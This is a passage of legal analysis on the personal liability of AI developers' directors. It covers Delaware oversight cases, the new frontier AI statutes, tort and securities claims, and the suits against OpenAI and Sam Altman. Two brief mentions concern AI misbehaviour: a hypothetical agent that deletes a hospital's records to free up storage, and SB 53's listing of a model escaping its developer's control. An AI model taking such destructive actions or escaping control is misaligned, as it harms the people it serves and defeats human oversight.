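Only some reports would create this exposure. Two US senators wrote to Regions urging it to stop charging overdraft fees during the pandemic, but McCormick did not count their letters as red flags because the letters did not accuse the bank of breaking the law. A regulator's order against another bank was not a red flag by itself either, since it mainly concerned different violations. The whistleblower's complaint, by contrast, concerned Regions' own practice. For Larkfield, a newspaper article about the dangers of AI agents would probably be too general. The report of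 forty thefts is much closer to a red flag, and would be closer still if a lawyer had added that continuing to offer the agent was illegal.

A committee that receives such a report must respond in good faith, but it does not have to withdraw the agent at once. Boeing's response to the 2024 door plug accident is a useful model. Zurn recounts that the directors' safety committee held its first meetings promptly, then arranged for some of its members to join a factory inspection held thirteen days after the accident. The factory paused production a week later, and in April management gave the committee the first version of a safety and quality plan.

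Courts also give boards time to fix problems. Zurn quotes an earlier decision, *Clem v. Skinner*, that claims which "quibble with the timing or success of corrective action necessarily fail". The board in *Clem* had met several times to oversee changes to the company's billing after a federal demand for information. McCormick distinguished the case from *Brewer* partly because the federal demand contained no accusation that the company had broken the law. If Larkfield's committee kept the agent online for a month because a sudden shutdown would leave customers' bills unpaid, it would have a reasonable defense. If the committee knew that the service was illegal and waited to protect subscription revenue, its position would resemble that of the Regions board.

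Boards without a formal reversal right face much of the same liability risk, since they can usually order executives to withdraw a model. But a formal right makes it harder for directors to argue that incident reports were someone else's responsibility. It can also expose directors who had no part in the release to liability. A director who joined Larkfield's safety committee a month after the launch could be liable for knowingly ignoring the next report of thefts, though not for approving the agent.

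## Whether harm from a released model counts as a breach of law or a business risk

In the Larkfield example, the directors lost their best defense when a regulator's order made the company's 1-in-100 limit binding. The argument that approval rights expose directors to liability is therefore strongest when a harmful release breaks the law. If the release is lawful, there is a stronger argument that those rights protect them. Whether a harmful release counts as a legal violation or a business risk depends on how Delaware courts distinguish the two and on a small group of new AI statutes.

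### Lawful risks that went badly

Citigroup held about $55 billion of investments tied to subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit) when the US housing market turned down. In January 2008 the bank reported a further $18.1 billion write-down and a quarterly loss of $9.83 billion. Its stockholders sued, alleging that the directors had ignored red flags in pursuit of short-term profit. The red flags they cited were mostly public signs of a worsening market, such as a 2005 newspaper column about a housing bubble, the bankruptcies of subprime lenders and cuts in bond ratings.

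Chandler (2009), in *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the oversight claims. He thought it almost impossible for a judge to tell in hindsight whether directors had evaluated a risk properly. If stockholders could recover for a failure to monitor business risk, courts would have to judge whether business decisions were prudent, which the business judgment rule is meant to prevent. Troutman's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses Claims for Breach of Fiduciary Duty* (2009) notes that he let one claim continue, over a $68 million severance package for the departing chief executive.

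In *Citigroup*, Chandler did not rule out a duty to oversee business risk. Gentile and Christensen (2009) read the decision as the first to acknowledge such a duty, but also as making claims based on it even harder to win than ordinary oversight claims. Potter Anderson's *In re Citigroup Inc., S'holder Deriv. Lit* summarizes the result as meaning that directors are not personally liable for failing to monitor ordinary business risks unless they acted in bad faith.

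The Court of Chancery dismissed a similar suit against Goldman Sachs's directors in 2011. Stockholders said the investment bank encouraged reckless trading by paying employees a large share of its revenue. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock noted that the court had never definitively decided whether the oversight duty covers business risk. He held that risky but lawful conduct does not put a board on notice of illegality.

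Like the later ruling on Boeing's production targets, this reasoning would protect directors who approved a dangerous but lawful release in good faith.

### Harm that outsiders cause

Many feared uses of AI models involve criminals, and Glasscock considered harm caused by criminals in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022). The case concerned SolarWinds, which sold software for managing computer networks. Hackers, whom the stockholders described as Russian, hid malicious code in the software's updates and used it to break into the systems of companies and government agencies. The attack affected up to 18,000 customers, and SolarWinds's stock lost almost 40% of its value.

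The directors oversaw cybersecurity poorly. The full board never discussed it in the 26 months between the company's stock market listing and the attack. One committee heard a single briefing on it and never held a possible follow-up discussion. The company used the password "solarwinds123" until at least November 2019.

Glasscock agreed that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a company like SolarWinds but dismissed the suit. Two functioning committees were responsible for cybersecurity, and he saw the briefing as oversight, not a red flag. Nobody had told the directors about the password. Their failure to ask the committees for a report suggested carelessness at most. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in May 2023 in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle*.

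The stockholders also argued that SolarWinds had broken the law, citing guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a guide from the New York Stock Exchange. Glasscock held that neither was positive law on how a company must manage cybersecurity. The SEC's guidance dealt with disclosure, and the stockholders had not alleged that the exchange's guide was binding. An AI developer's voluntary safety pledge, or a government institute's advice on testing, would have the same weakness as evidence of a legal breach.

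Glasscock also doubted that a crime by outsiders was connected closely enough to the board. He cited an earlier decision about a data breach at Marriott, in which the court described the company as the victim of an illegal act, not the perpetrator. Sidley Austin's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* describes a ruling that applied similar reasoning to investments that failed because of alleged wrongdoing by "loosely connected third parties".

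Larkfield's directors could use this argument, since thieves took the customers' money. But the comparison with SolarWinds is imperfect, because its attackers broke into the company's own systems, whereas someone who misuses a released model is using a product the company chose to offer. Larkfield's directors had also read about the exact trick the thieves used. The argument would not help if no criminal were involved, for example if an AI agent deleted a hospital's records to free up storage space.

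### Minor breaches and honest disagreements

A breach of law does not automatically expose directors to liability. Will (2024), in *In re TransUnion Derivative Stockholder Litigation*, wrote that the risks a board ignores must be "legal violations so obvious and material that disregarding them amounts to bad faith".

TransUnion, a credit reporting company, accepted a consent order from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in January 2017 after the bureau found its advertising deceptive. It paid a $3 million penalty and set aside $13.9 million for customers. The order also required specific changes to the company's advertisements. In May 2019 the bureau informed TransUnion that it might have violated several of these terms, and in November 2022 the bureau sued.

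The remaining disputes were small. TransUnion told customers that lenders "may not" use the same credit score, where the order suggested "not likely". It printed a heading in 19.63-point type instead of 24-point so it would fit on one line. It also left a consent box out of advertisements on other companies' websites because it thought the order did not cover them.

The stockholders argued that the directors had knowingly broken the law for profit, as in *Massey*. Will rejected this and wrote that "imperfect compliance is not bad faith". The directors had received regular reports on the company's efforts to comply. A former enforcement lawyer at the bureau had advised the company that it could wait for the bureau to respond to its compliance plan before carrying the plan out. The bureau never responded. It disagreed with the lawyer's advice, but Will saw no sign that the directors had relied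 on that advice in bad faith.

She contrasted the case with *Louisiana Municipal Police Employees' Retirement System v. Pyott*, in which directors of the drugmaker Allergan had allegedly approved business plans that depended on illegal marketing. Allergan pleaded guilty and paid $375 million in criminal fines. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the *Pyott* decision on other grounds, but the allegation remains a good example of how a board's approval can lead to an oversight claim.

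*TransUnion* is the closest Delaware precedent for a developer that departs from a binding safety rule. It protects directors who know a regulator reads the rule differently, if they have an honest basis for their own reading and keep working on compliance. It would not help directors who agree that the release is illegal and go ahead for the revenue. That conduct is closer to the allegation that survived in *Brewer*.

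### Grave danger without a statute

Suppose no law applies to a release. The safety staff tell the directors that a new model will probably help someone cause mass deaths, and that the lawsuits would bankrupt the company. The directors believe them but release the model anyway because a competitor's launch is two days away.

In *Bingle*, Glasscock left some room for a claim on facts like these. He wrote that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, but that he could "envision an extreme hypothetical" in which directors' bad faith would lead to it. He did not describe the hypothetical, and in a footnote he cited Chandler's warning against such claims. The securities lawyer Cara Peterman told SC Media the opinion acknowledged that an "egregious" failure to oversee a business risk might be enough for liability.

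The legal argument for including grave safety risks in directors' oversight duties starts from the definition of bad faith. Glasscock quoted three versions from the Delaware Supreme Court's earlier Disney decision, and only one requires an intent to break the law. Directors also act in bad faith if they intentionally pursue a purpose other than the company's best interests, or intentionally fail to act when they know they have a duty to act. Directors who approve a release they expect to destroy the company could fit either description.

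A second argument is that statutes are often passed after a danger has appeared. If only positive law counts, directors face the least liability risk from a new technology before it is regulated. Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, writes in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can itself become a mission-critical risk. He describes red flags as signs that a company is exposed to "material risk", which is broader than Will's requirement of a legal violation. But he does not think AI changes the legal test, and liability would still require bad faith.

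One objection is that judges would struggle to confine the exception to extreme cases. After a disaster, almost any warning looks grave, and a plaintiff could describe an ordinary safety disagreement as a prediction of catastrophe. Another is that directors owe their duties to the corporation, so if they honestly believed that a release would profit the company despite a serious danger to strangers, they could say that they were pursuing its interests.

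The exception therefore seems likely to cover very few releases. It would probably matter more to a board that made no effort to learn about a catastrophic risk than to one that studied the risk and voted. So where no statute applies, an approval right is more likely to help directors than to harm them.

### What the new AI laws require

Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) argued that AI regulation was too fractured to give boards a baseline of compliance. That is fair for the companies the article mainly addresses, which use AI tools in their work. The largest developers have had a clearer baseline since January 1, 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect.

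SB 53 applies most of its duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and comply with a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers only certain causes:

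- expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model's escape from its developer's or user's control

The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, how it applies safeguards, and how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

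SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. A company could publish a framework that permits a high level of risk, follow it exactly and comply with the law. But a company that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" can be fined.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires a developer to follow its published framework and shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

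Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Like the other two laws, it relies on transparency and reporting rather than a general ban. An audit could still matter to directors, because an auditor's finding that the company broke the law would be much harder to dismiss than a complaint from its own staff.

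The European Union's AI Act goes further than the state laws because its duty to mitigate risk does not depend on what a developer has promised. Since August 2, 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not automatically ban the release of models above a certain level of danger, but the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

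A voluntary EU code of practice comes closer to a rule on when a model can be released. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, so departing from the code is not in itself illegal.

Delaware directors probably cannot ignore the EU's rules just because those rules are foreign. Will cites *Metro Communication v. Advanced Mobilecomm*, a case involving alleged bribes in Brazil, for the principle that a fiduciary may not choose to run a business illegally.

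### Approving a release that breaks the framework

These laws suggest that directors could face a Massey claim for approving a release that breaches their company's safety framework, though no Delaware court has yet tested this inference. Before 2026, such a release broke a promise. If California's law applies, it is now also a violation that the state can penalize. Directors who know this and vote for the release have knowingly caused the company to break the law, which is the basis of a Massey claim.

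Suppose Larkfield is large enough for SB 53 to apply. Its framework bars the release of any model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon until two independent filters are working. The directors learn from a briefing paper that the new model has this ability, that only one filter works and that the company's lawyers consider the release a violation. The board votes to release the model anyway. The directors can no longer use the defense that worked in *Bingle*, that there was no positive law to break.

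The inference is sound as far as it goes, but a plaintiff would still have to overcome several difficulties.

Larkfield could argue that the violation is not serious enough for director liability because the maximum fine is only $1 million. This defense is weak if the directors accepted the fine in order to launch early, which *Massey* rules out. A judge following *TransUnion* would probably look at the importance of the rule itself. Releasing a model without a required filter against biological weapons is a serious breach, unlike publishing a report two days late.

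Larkfield could also change its framework. SB 53 allows a developer to make a material change if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the directors lawfully amended the framework to require one filter and then approved the release, the company would not have broken its framework, and the same dangerous decision would be a business judgment. But if their own board papers contradicted the published justification, it could be a separate violation, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

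Finally, the violation has to be connected to the company's loss. If a terrorist used information that the missing filter would have blocked, the connection would be strong. If the company instead lost $400 million because thieves tricked the model into making payments, the loss would be unrelated to the missing filter, and the stockholder might recover only the fine and related costs.

The original Larkfield release would probably not have broken SB 53. The thefts did not approach $1 billion, and a limit on mistaken payments has little to do with catastrophic risk. Many other harms a model could cause, such as bad medical advice or libel, would probably also fall outside the statute. Other laws may cover those harms, including the consumer-protection statutes that states have begun to use against AI companies, but the frontier statutes would not make every harmful release illegal.

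The new laws could make approval rights more important, although directors with only a notice right could face the same claim. A framework has to describe the company's internal governance. If the company promises in it that the board will approve each high-risk release, skipping the vote is itself a breach, and the state can enforce an approval right that was previously an internal policy.

### Whether vague frameworks are safer for directors

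If breaking a specific promise can make a release illegal, a company's lawyers have a reason to avoid specific promises. Compare two rules:

- "We will not release a model that scores above 20% on this test."
- "We will release a model only if we consider its risks appropriately managed."

A model that scores 27% clearly breaks the first rule. Under the second rule, directors can almost always say they thought the risks were under control, and a plaintiff would need evidence that they did not believe it.

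*TransUnion* shows the difference on a small scale. The order required the company only to "substantially" state the suggested wording, so the company could argue that "may not" was close enough. It could not argue this about the heading, which was supposed to be twice the size of the text, and had to explain why it had used smaller type. The breach did no damage to the directors because it was trivial, but a clear breach of a biological weapons threshold would not be trivial.

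The new laws give companies some incentive to write vague frameworks, and SB 53 does little to prevent this. It lists the subjects a framework must cover and leaves the company to describe its own approach to each. A company that sets a strict numerical limit takes on more legal risk than a competitor that promises to use good judgment, even if the models they release are equally dangerous.

The benefit of vague rules is limited. A framework that said almost nothing about thresholds might not satisfy the statute, and failing to publish a compliant one is also a violation. Vague rules also give directors less evidence that they had a real oversight system. A precise rule can protect them in the ordinary case, because a board that checks a model against a published limit and finds it passes has strong evidence of good faith.

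Regulators could reduce the incentive by setting some minimum thresholds, so that cautious companies would not take on legal risks that their competitors avoid. Companies could also write precise limits with a procedure for exceptions, such as a written explanation and a vote of the full board. A release under that procedure would comply with the framework, and the record would show why the directors allowed it.

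### Derivative suits over AI products

Stockholders suing over AI have so far relied mainly on older laws. On November 11, 2026, Alphabet stockholder Phil Rosen filed a derivative suit over how Google trained its models. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data*, reports that the case, *Rosen v. Pichai*, is in federal district court in San Jose, California. The defendants are ten directors, including chief executive Sundar Pichai and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and three other officers.

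The complaint accuses the defendants of adopting an unlawful business strategy. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) reports the main allegations that Google trained models including Gemini and the image generator Imagen on pirated books and copied images, and took music from YouTube. Google also allegedly extracted "voiceprints" from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded speech without the written consent that an Illinois privacy law requires. Rosen says the company chose to "ask forgiveness not approval" instead of using a clean dataset.

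The alleged red flags are mostly other lawsuits, including copyright suits against Google from 2023 and 2024 and a biometric privacy case that it settled for $100 million. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* quotes the complaint's description of a "tidal wave of litigation". Rosen wants damages for Alphabet, the return of executives' pay and better board oversight of copyright and privacy compliance. As of November 29, Alphabet had not responded, and no court had ruled on the allegations.

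Alphabet is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law should govern the claims about its directors' duties even in a California court. Rosen alleges violations of actual statutes, which avoids the main problem in *Citigroup* and *Bingle*, but he still has to show that the directors knew the training was illegal. Pending lawsuits are weak evidence of that if the law is unsettled. Will cited an earlier decision in which litigation over a "hotly disputed" violation did not support an inference that the board knowingly allowed it. The settled privacy case may help him more if it concerned similar conduct, though companies often settle without admitting that they broke the law.

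Rosen also says in the complaint that Alphabet overpaid when it spent $169.6 billion on its own shares between April 2023 and November 2025, because investors did not know about the legal risks in its AI business. In Citigroup, a direct precedent, stockholders also challenged buybacks at inflated prices, and Chandler dismissed the claim because they had not shown demand futility. Rosen may have a better argument about the board's independence, since Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of Alphabet's voting power.

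Apple faces a similar suit. According to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*, a stockholder told a federal court in California that Apple's directors and executives knowingly used copyrighted works to develop its AI services. Bot Mutiny's *Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System Sues Alphabet Directors* (2026) describes a case over years of alleged privacy violations, not AI models.

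The AI complaints against Alphabet and Apple concern how the companies obtained their training data, not whether their models were safe to release. A board with an approval right might still become involved in such a dispute if its release files showed that the training data included pirated books and that the company's lawyers thought using them was illegal.

A decision in these cases might also leave Delaware law unsettled, because a federal judge in California can interpret that law but cannot bind Delaware's courts. *Operational AI Washing*, a Law360 article by lawyers at the firm Akerman, found no final Delaware decision that applied the oversight duty to a failure of AI governance.

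## Personal liability to victims, regulators and investors

The two views compared so far both concern suits on the company's behalf. On a third view, whether a board approves releases or only receives notice of them matters most when someone else sues, such as an injured user, a state attorney general or an investor. A director who votes for a harmful release may have taken part in the company's wrong, while one who was only notified may not have.

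Delaware's usual protections for directors do little against such claims. An exculpation clause covers only directors' liability "to the corporation or its stockholders" for breach of fiduciary duty, so it has no effect on a third party's claim or an investor's claim under the federal securities laws. The demand requirement applies only to claims that belong to the company. The company can often reimburse a director who acted in good faith, but this doesn't prevent the director from being sued.

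### Taking part in a tort

Directors can be liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud) in which they personally took part, but they are not automatically liable for their company's torts. Pileggi (2016), in *Delaware Watch*, describes a Delaware ruling that a director or officer who participates in fraud cannot escape liability by arguing that the corporation may be liable too.

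Delaware courts require some form of involvement in the wrongdoing before they impose personal liability. Morris James' *Superior Court Explains When Officer Is Liable For Tort* summarizes a 2015 decision that knowing about wrongdoing is not enough, but that an officer who encourages or directs it can be liable without carrying it out. A 2017 decision adds that "mere nonfeasance", or failure to act, is not enough either, according to Morris James' *Superior Court Explains The Personal Participation Doctrine*. Plaintiffs generally cannot avoid these limits by accusing directors of conspiring with their own company or helping it commit a tort. Morris James reports that a 2024 ruling recognized an exception for people who act outside their corporate role or from personal motives.

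These rulings favor directors whose board has weaker authority over releases, because voting to release a model looks much like directing the release, while reading a notice and staying silent looks like nonfeasance by someone who knew.

### Frances T. and the duty to deal with a known danger

California law is stricter on directors who fail to act. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Assn* (1986), which arose from a wave of burglaries and robberies at a condominium development. A burglar broke into Frances T.'s home in April 1980. She and her neighbors asked the owners' association for better lighting, and when its board had done nothing by late August, she installed her own.

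The board ordered her to remove the new lights because they broke the development's rules. The new lights shared a circuit with the original ones, so when she obeyed on October 8, she had to turn off both. That night an intruder raped and robbed her in her unlit home.

The trial court dismissed her suit. The Supreme Court of California reinstated her negligence claims against the association and its individual directors. It held that the business judgment rule concerns what directors owe to the corporation and its members, and does not replace everyone's ordinary duty to avoid exposing others to an unreasonable risk of injury. A plaintiff can sue a director personally in either of two situations:

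- The director specifically authorized, directed or took part in the wrongful conduct.
- The director knew, or reasonably should have known, that a hazardous condition or activity under the directors' control could injure the plaintiff, and negligently failed to deal with it.

Frances T. alleged that the directors' order made her home darker, and that they left the general lighting problem unaddressed for about six months after they began looking into it.

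In either situation, the plaintiff must prove that an ordinarily prudent person who knew what the director knew would have acted differently. Because directors often have to decide with incomplete information, the court protected them unless their conduct was "clearly unreasonable" in the circumstances they knew about. They can also reasonably rely on expert advice, or delegate a decision to someone better placed to make it. This standard is still much easier for a plaintiff to meet than bad faith.

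Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, also sells an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Testers report that it called a dangerous drug combination safe in 3 of 100 trials. The board votes to release it without a warning, and a user in California dies after following its advice. The directors could defend an honest but terrible judgment about a lawful risk under Delaware's oversight cases, but the user's family could ask a jury under *Frances T.* to decide whether the vote was clearly unreasonable.

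The family's case would be harder if the directors had only received the test report. Under the older rule, directors do not owe outsiders damages for failing to act. Chief Justice Bird supported the result in *Frances T.* but wrote separately because she found this question more complex. She would hold a director liable for failing to act only if the director has a special relationship with the injured person, which can arise when the director takes on the company's duty to protect that person.

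The majority relied partly on a case in which a sawmill's manager had warned its president, who was also a director, that a line was poorly secured and might fall again. The president took no precautions within a reasonable time and was liable to a person injured when the line fell. But the majority also held that general authority over a company's affairs does not by itself create a duty to everyone the company might injure, and that directors must also know about the specific danger before they owe a duty.

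In California, a formal power to stop a release could therefore help a plaintiff show that the danger was under the directors' control, even if they never used that power. Directors with only a right to notice could argue that their general power over the company was too broad to create such a duty. A plaintiff would reply that the test report gave them specific knowledge and that they could have called a meeting.

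The table applies both states' rules to directors who read the warning about Larkfield's medicine assistant. Its conclusions are inferences, because the cases concerned fraud, buildings and machinery, not AI models.

| Form of authority | Under Delaware's participation rule | Under *Frances T.* |
|---|---|---|
| Approval right | A yes vote probably counts as directing the release | Liable if the vote was clearly unreasonable |
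| Veto or delay right | Silence is probably nonfeasance | Possibly liable, because the directors could have stopped or postponed this release |
| Reversal right | Leaving the model available is probably nonfeasance | Possibly liable once the directors know of the danger |
| Notice right | Knowledge alone is not enough | Possibly liable, but the directors have a better argument that the release was outside their control |

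*Frances T.* has limits. The court decided only whether the complaint stated a claim, so the directors could still show that they had acted reasonably or that the link between the lights and the attack was too remote. The association also resembled a landlord, which has an established duty to protect tenants, and its board had made a decision about one resident's own lights. An AI developer's directors are usually much further removed from any particular user. The Los Angeles Times' *Condo Boards May Be Liable in Crimes, Justices Rule* reports that Justice Stanley Mosk, in dissent, warned of "unwarranted and potentially substantial civil liability" for such associations and their directors.

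The kind of harm also matters, because courts have mostly limited personal liability for participating in a company's negligence to cases of physical injury. The family of the dead user would therefore have a stronger claim than the customers whose money Larkfield's payment agent sent to thieves. The directors could still be liable if a criminal caused the injury, because the court in *Frances T.* asked whether the directors in that case could have foreseen that type of harm.

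### Which state's law applies

Incorporating in Delaware does not let a developer apply Delaware's narrower rule to all its users. The internal affairs doctrine applies the law of the state of incorporation to relationships inside the company, such as those between directors and stockholders, but not to outsiders' injuries.

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Brola v. Lundgren* (2025), a stockholder argued that a director's sexual harassment of two employees was a breach of fiduciary duty. Vice Chancellor Will rejected the claim. McCarter's *Chancery upholds and emphasizes distinction between fiduciary and personal misconduct* explains that she thought Delaware should not stretch its corporate law beyond a company's internal relationships into an area where other federal and state laws already protected the victims.

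A court hearing an injured person's claim uses its own state's choice-of-law rules to decide which state's tort law applies. These rules vary by state, but they generally give weight to where the injury happened and where the defendants acted. A user hurt in California by a company based there would have a good argument for applying California law. If the user was hurt elsewhere, the same company's directors could face a narrower liability rule.

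### Criminal liability under United States v. Park

The responsible corporate officer doctrine ties liability to authority even more directly. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court considered the conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a food retailer with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found evidence of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the FDA wrote to Park about it in January 1972. Inspectors found more evidence that March. Park testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. A jury convicted him anyway, and the trial judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

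The Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to show that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he had failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. Executives can argue in their defense that they were powerless to prevent the violation.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies mainly to public welfare statutes, such as food and drug law, that create crimes without requiring a guilty state of mind. Food and drug offenses of this kind are usually misdemeanors, but they can lead to jail. Two executives of an egg producer received three-month sentences after a 2010 salmonella outbreak. Some environmental statutes, including the Clean Water Act, name responsible corporate officers as possible defendants.

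None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois appears to adopt the doctrine. California's SB 53, for example, subjects the developer to civil penalties but creates no crime for its officers. Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged role in a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. But ordinary criminal law usually requires prosecutors to prove what a defendant knew or intended.

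If a legislature did apply *Park* to AI releases, an approval right would expose directors to more legal risk than almost any other authority they could hold, because it would show that the board had both the responsibility and the power to prevent an illegal release. Individual directors would have one good argument, which is that a board acts by majority vote and no director can block a release alone. But only a director who voted no and lost could say that nothing more was possible.

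### Claims by investors

Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 makes people who control a company liable for its securities violations. An investor must prove that the company committed a violation, usually by misleading investors deliberately or recklessly, and that the defendant controlled the company. Defendants can avoid liability if they acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the investor must also show that the defendant culpably participated in the violation. The court that covers New York requires this, but the one that covers California does not.

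A seat on the board is usually not enough to prove control, and a right to approve models adds only a little, because it gives directors power over a product rather than over what the company tells investors about it. The right would matter more if the company made claims to investors about something the directors had reviewed when approving a model. Suppose Larkfield announces that its new model passed every safety test, a week after its directors approved the model despite reading that it had failed two of them. Investors could use the approval file to argue that the directors had not acted in good faith when they let the announcement stand.

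A prospectus creates a more serious risk for outside directors, those who are not executives. When a company sells shares to the public, it files a registration statement that includes the prospectus. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, everyone who was a director at the time of filing can be liable if the statement contained a material falsehood or misleading omission. Investors do not have to prove intent to deceive. A director's main defense is that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the statement was true. Outside directors who did not know of the falsehood normally pay only in proportion to their fault.

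Suppose Larkfield's prospectus says that a committee of independent directors approves every release, but the committee only receives an email after each launch. If the public learns this after an accident and the share price falls, investors could sue the whole board. The committee members would struggle to defend themselves, because they would have known that they did not vote on releases. Their lack of approval power would not protect them, since the liability comes from the prospectus saying they had it. The same claim would not arise if the prospectus accurately described the committee's right as one to receive notice.

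Directors could also argue that the description wasn't important to a reasonable investor, or reduce the damages by showing that the share price fell for a different reason. Still, investors' claims can get further than oversight claims. The federal securities claims against Boeing's directors survived a motion to dismiss, but the 2026 oversight suit did not.

### The suits against Sam Altman

Victims and governments have begun to sue OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that, by September 4, 2026, the company faced more than 50 suits over alleged harm to ChatGPT users or people around them. Some of these suits also name Altman.

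Many of the private suits concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They alleged that Altman rushed the model's release and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test it. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents people suing technology companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of them over the suicide of a 15-year-old. It expects them to join a group of ChatGPT cases that a San Francisco court is handling together.

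Florida's attorney general sued on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and Altman, and its account of the GPT-4o release reads much like a claim that he took part in a tort. It alleges that:

- OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a competing release by Google.
- The company evaluated the model for one week, although it needed months of testing.
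- Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time.
- He also personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, includes claims for negligence, gross negligence and unfair or deceptive business practices. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation of its consumer-protection law. A violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. A careless violation can therefore count as willful, but carelessness would not be enough to win a suit for failed oversight. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) calls the decision to name Altman an unusual escalation.

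Approval is also relevant to whether Florida courts have jurisdiction over Altman, who lives in California. The state argues that they do because he took part in "creating, directing, delivering, or approving" the conduct that affected Floridians. A plaintiff could make the same argument about an out-of-state director who voted for a release.

British Columbia's suit, filed in San Francisco on September 21, concerns a decision made after release. OpenAI's safety team had flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that Altman and other leaders overruled team members who recommended contacting the police. The company deactivated the account instead, and according to Harrison Dupré, Van Rootselaar opened another. The province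 also complains that OpenAI would not give it the chat records, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on October 23, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the state alleges that the defendants misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and broke a law that protects children online. The petition opens with a 2015 remark attributed to Altman that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". In the reported claims, Texas accuses the defendants as a group and alleges less about Altman's own decisions than Florida does.

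These are all allegations, and no court appears to have decided by late October 2026 whether Altman can be personally liable. OpenAI is contesting the underlying theory in at least one case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argues it could not have known what the Florida State University shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts agree that the company committed no tort, no executive or director could be liable for taking part in one.

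### Whether a board's vote counts as participation

In *Frances T.*, the Supreme Court of California quoted a federal ruling that "a director who actually votes for the commission of a tort is personally liable". But the court required the plaintiff to prove that each director had been individually negligent, and let directors show that they had opposed the decision or taken no part in it. If Larkfield's board approved the medicine assistant by seven votes to three, the family could try to hold the seven liable. The three dissenters would have a strong defense, so a director who objects has reason to make sure the minutes record the objection.

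Voting for a release does not automatically make a director a participant in a tort. Directors could argue that they reasonably relied on a safety committee or an outside expert. That defense would be weaker if they had approved the release without asking about safety. *Lothrop v. Chirob, Inc* (2005), a Vermont trial court decision, quotes the principle that directors who approve a fraudulent act cannot plead ignorance of facts they had a duty to know.

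So far, plaintiffs have shown little interest in outside directors. Florida's complaint names none, and Altman is the individual defendant in the reported suits by Texas and British Columbia. He also sits on OpenAI's board, but these suits mainly concern his conduct as chief executive. Three government suits against one company are too few to show how often outside directors face such claims across the industry.

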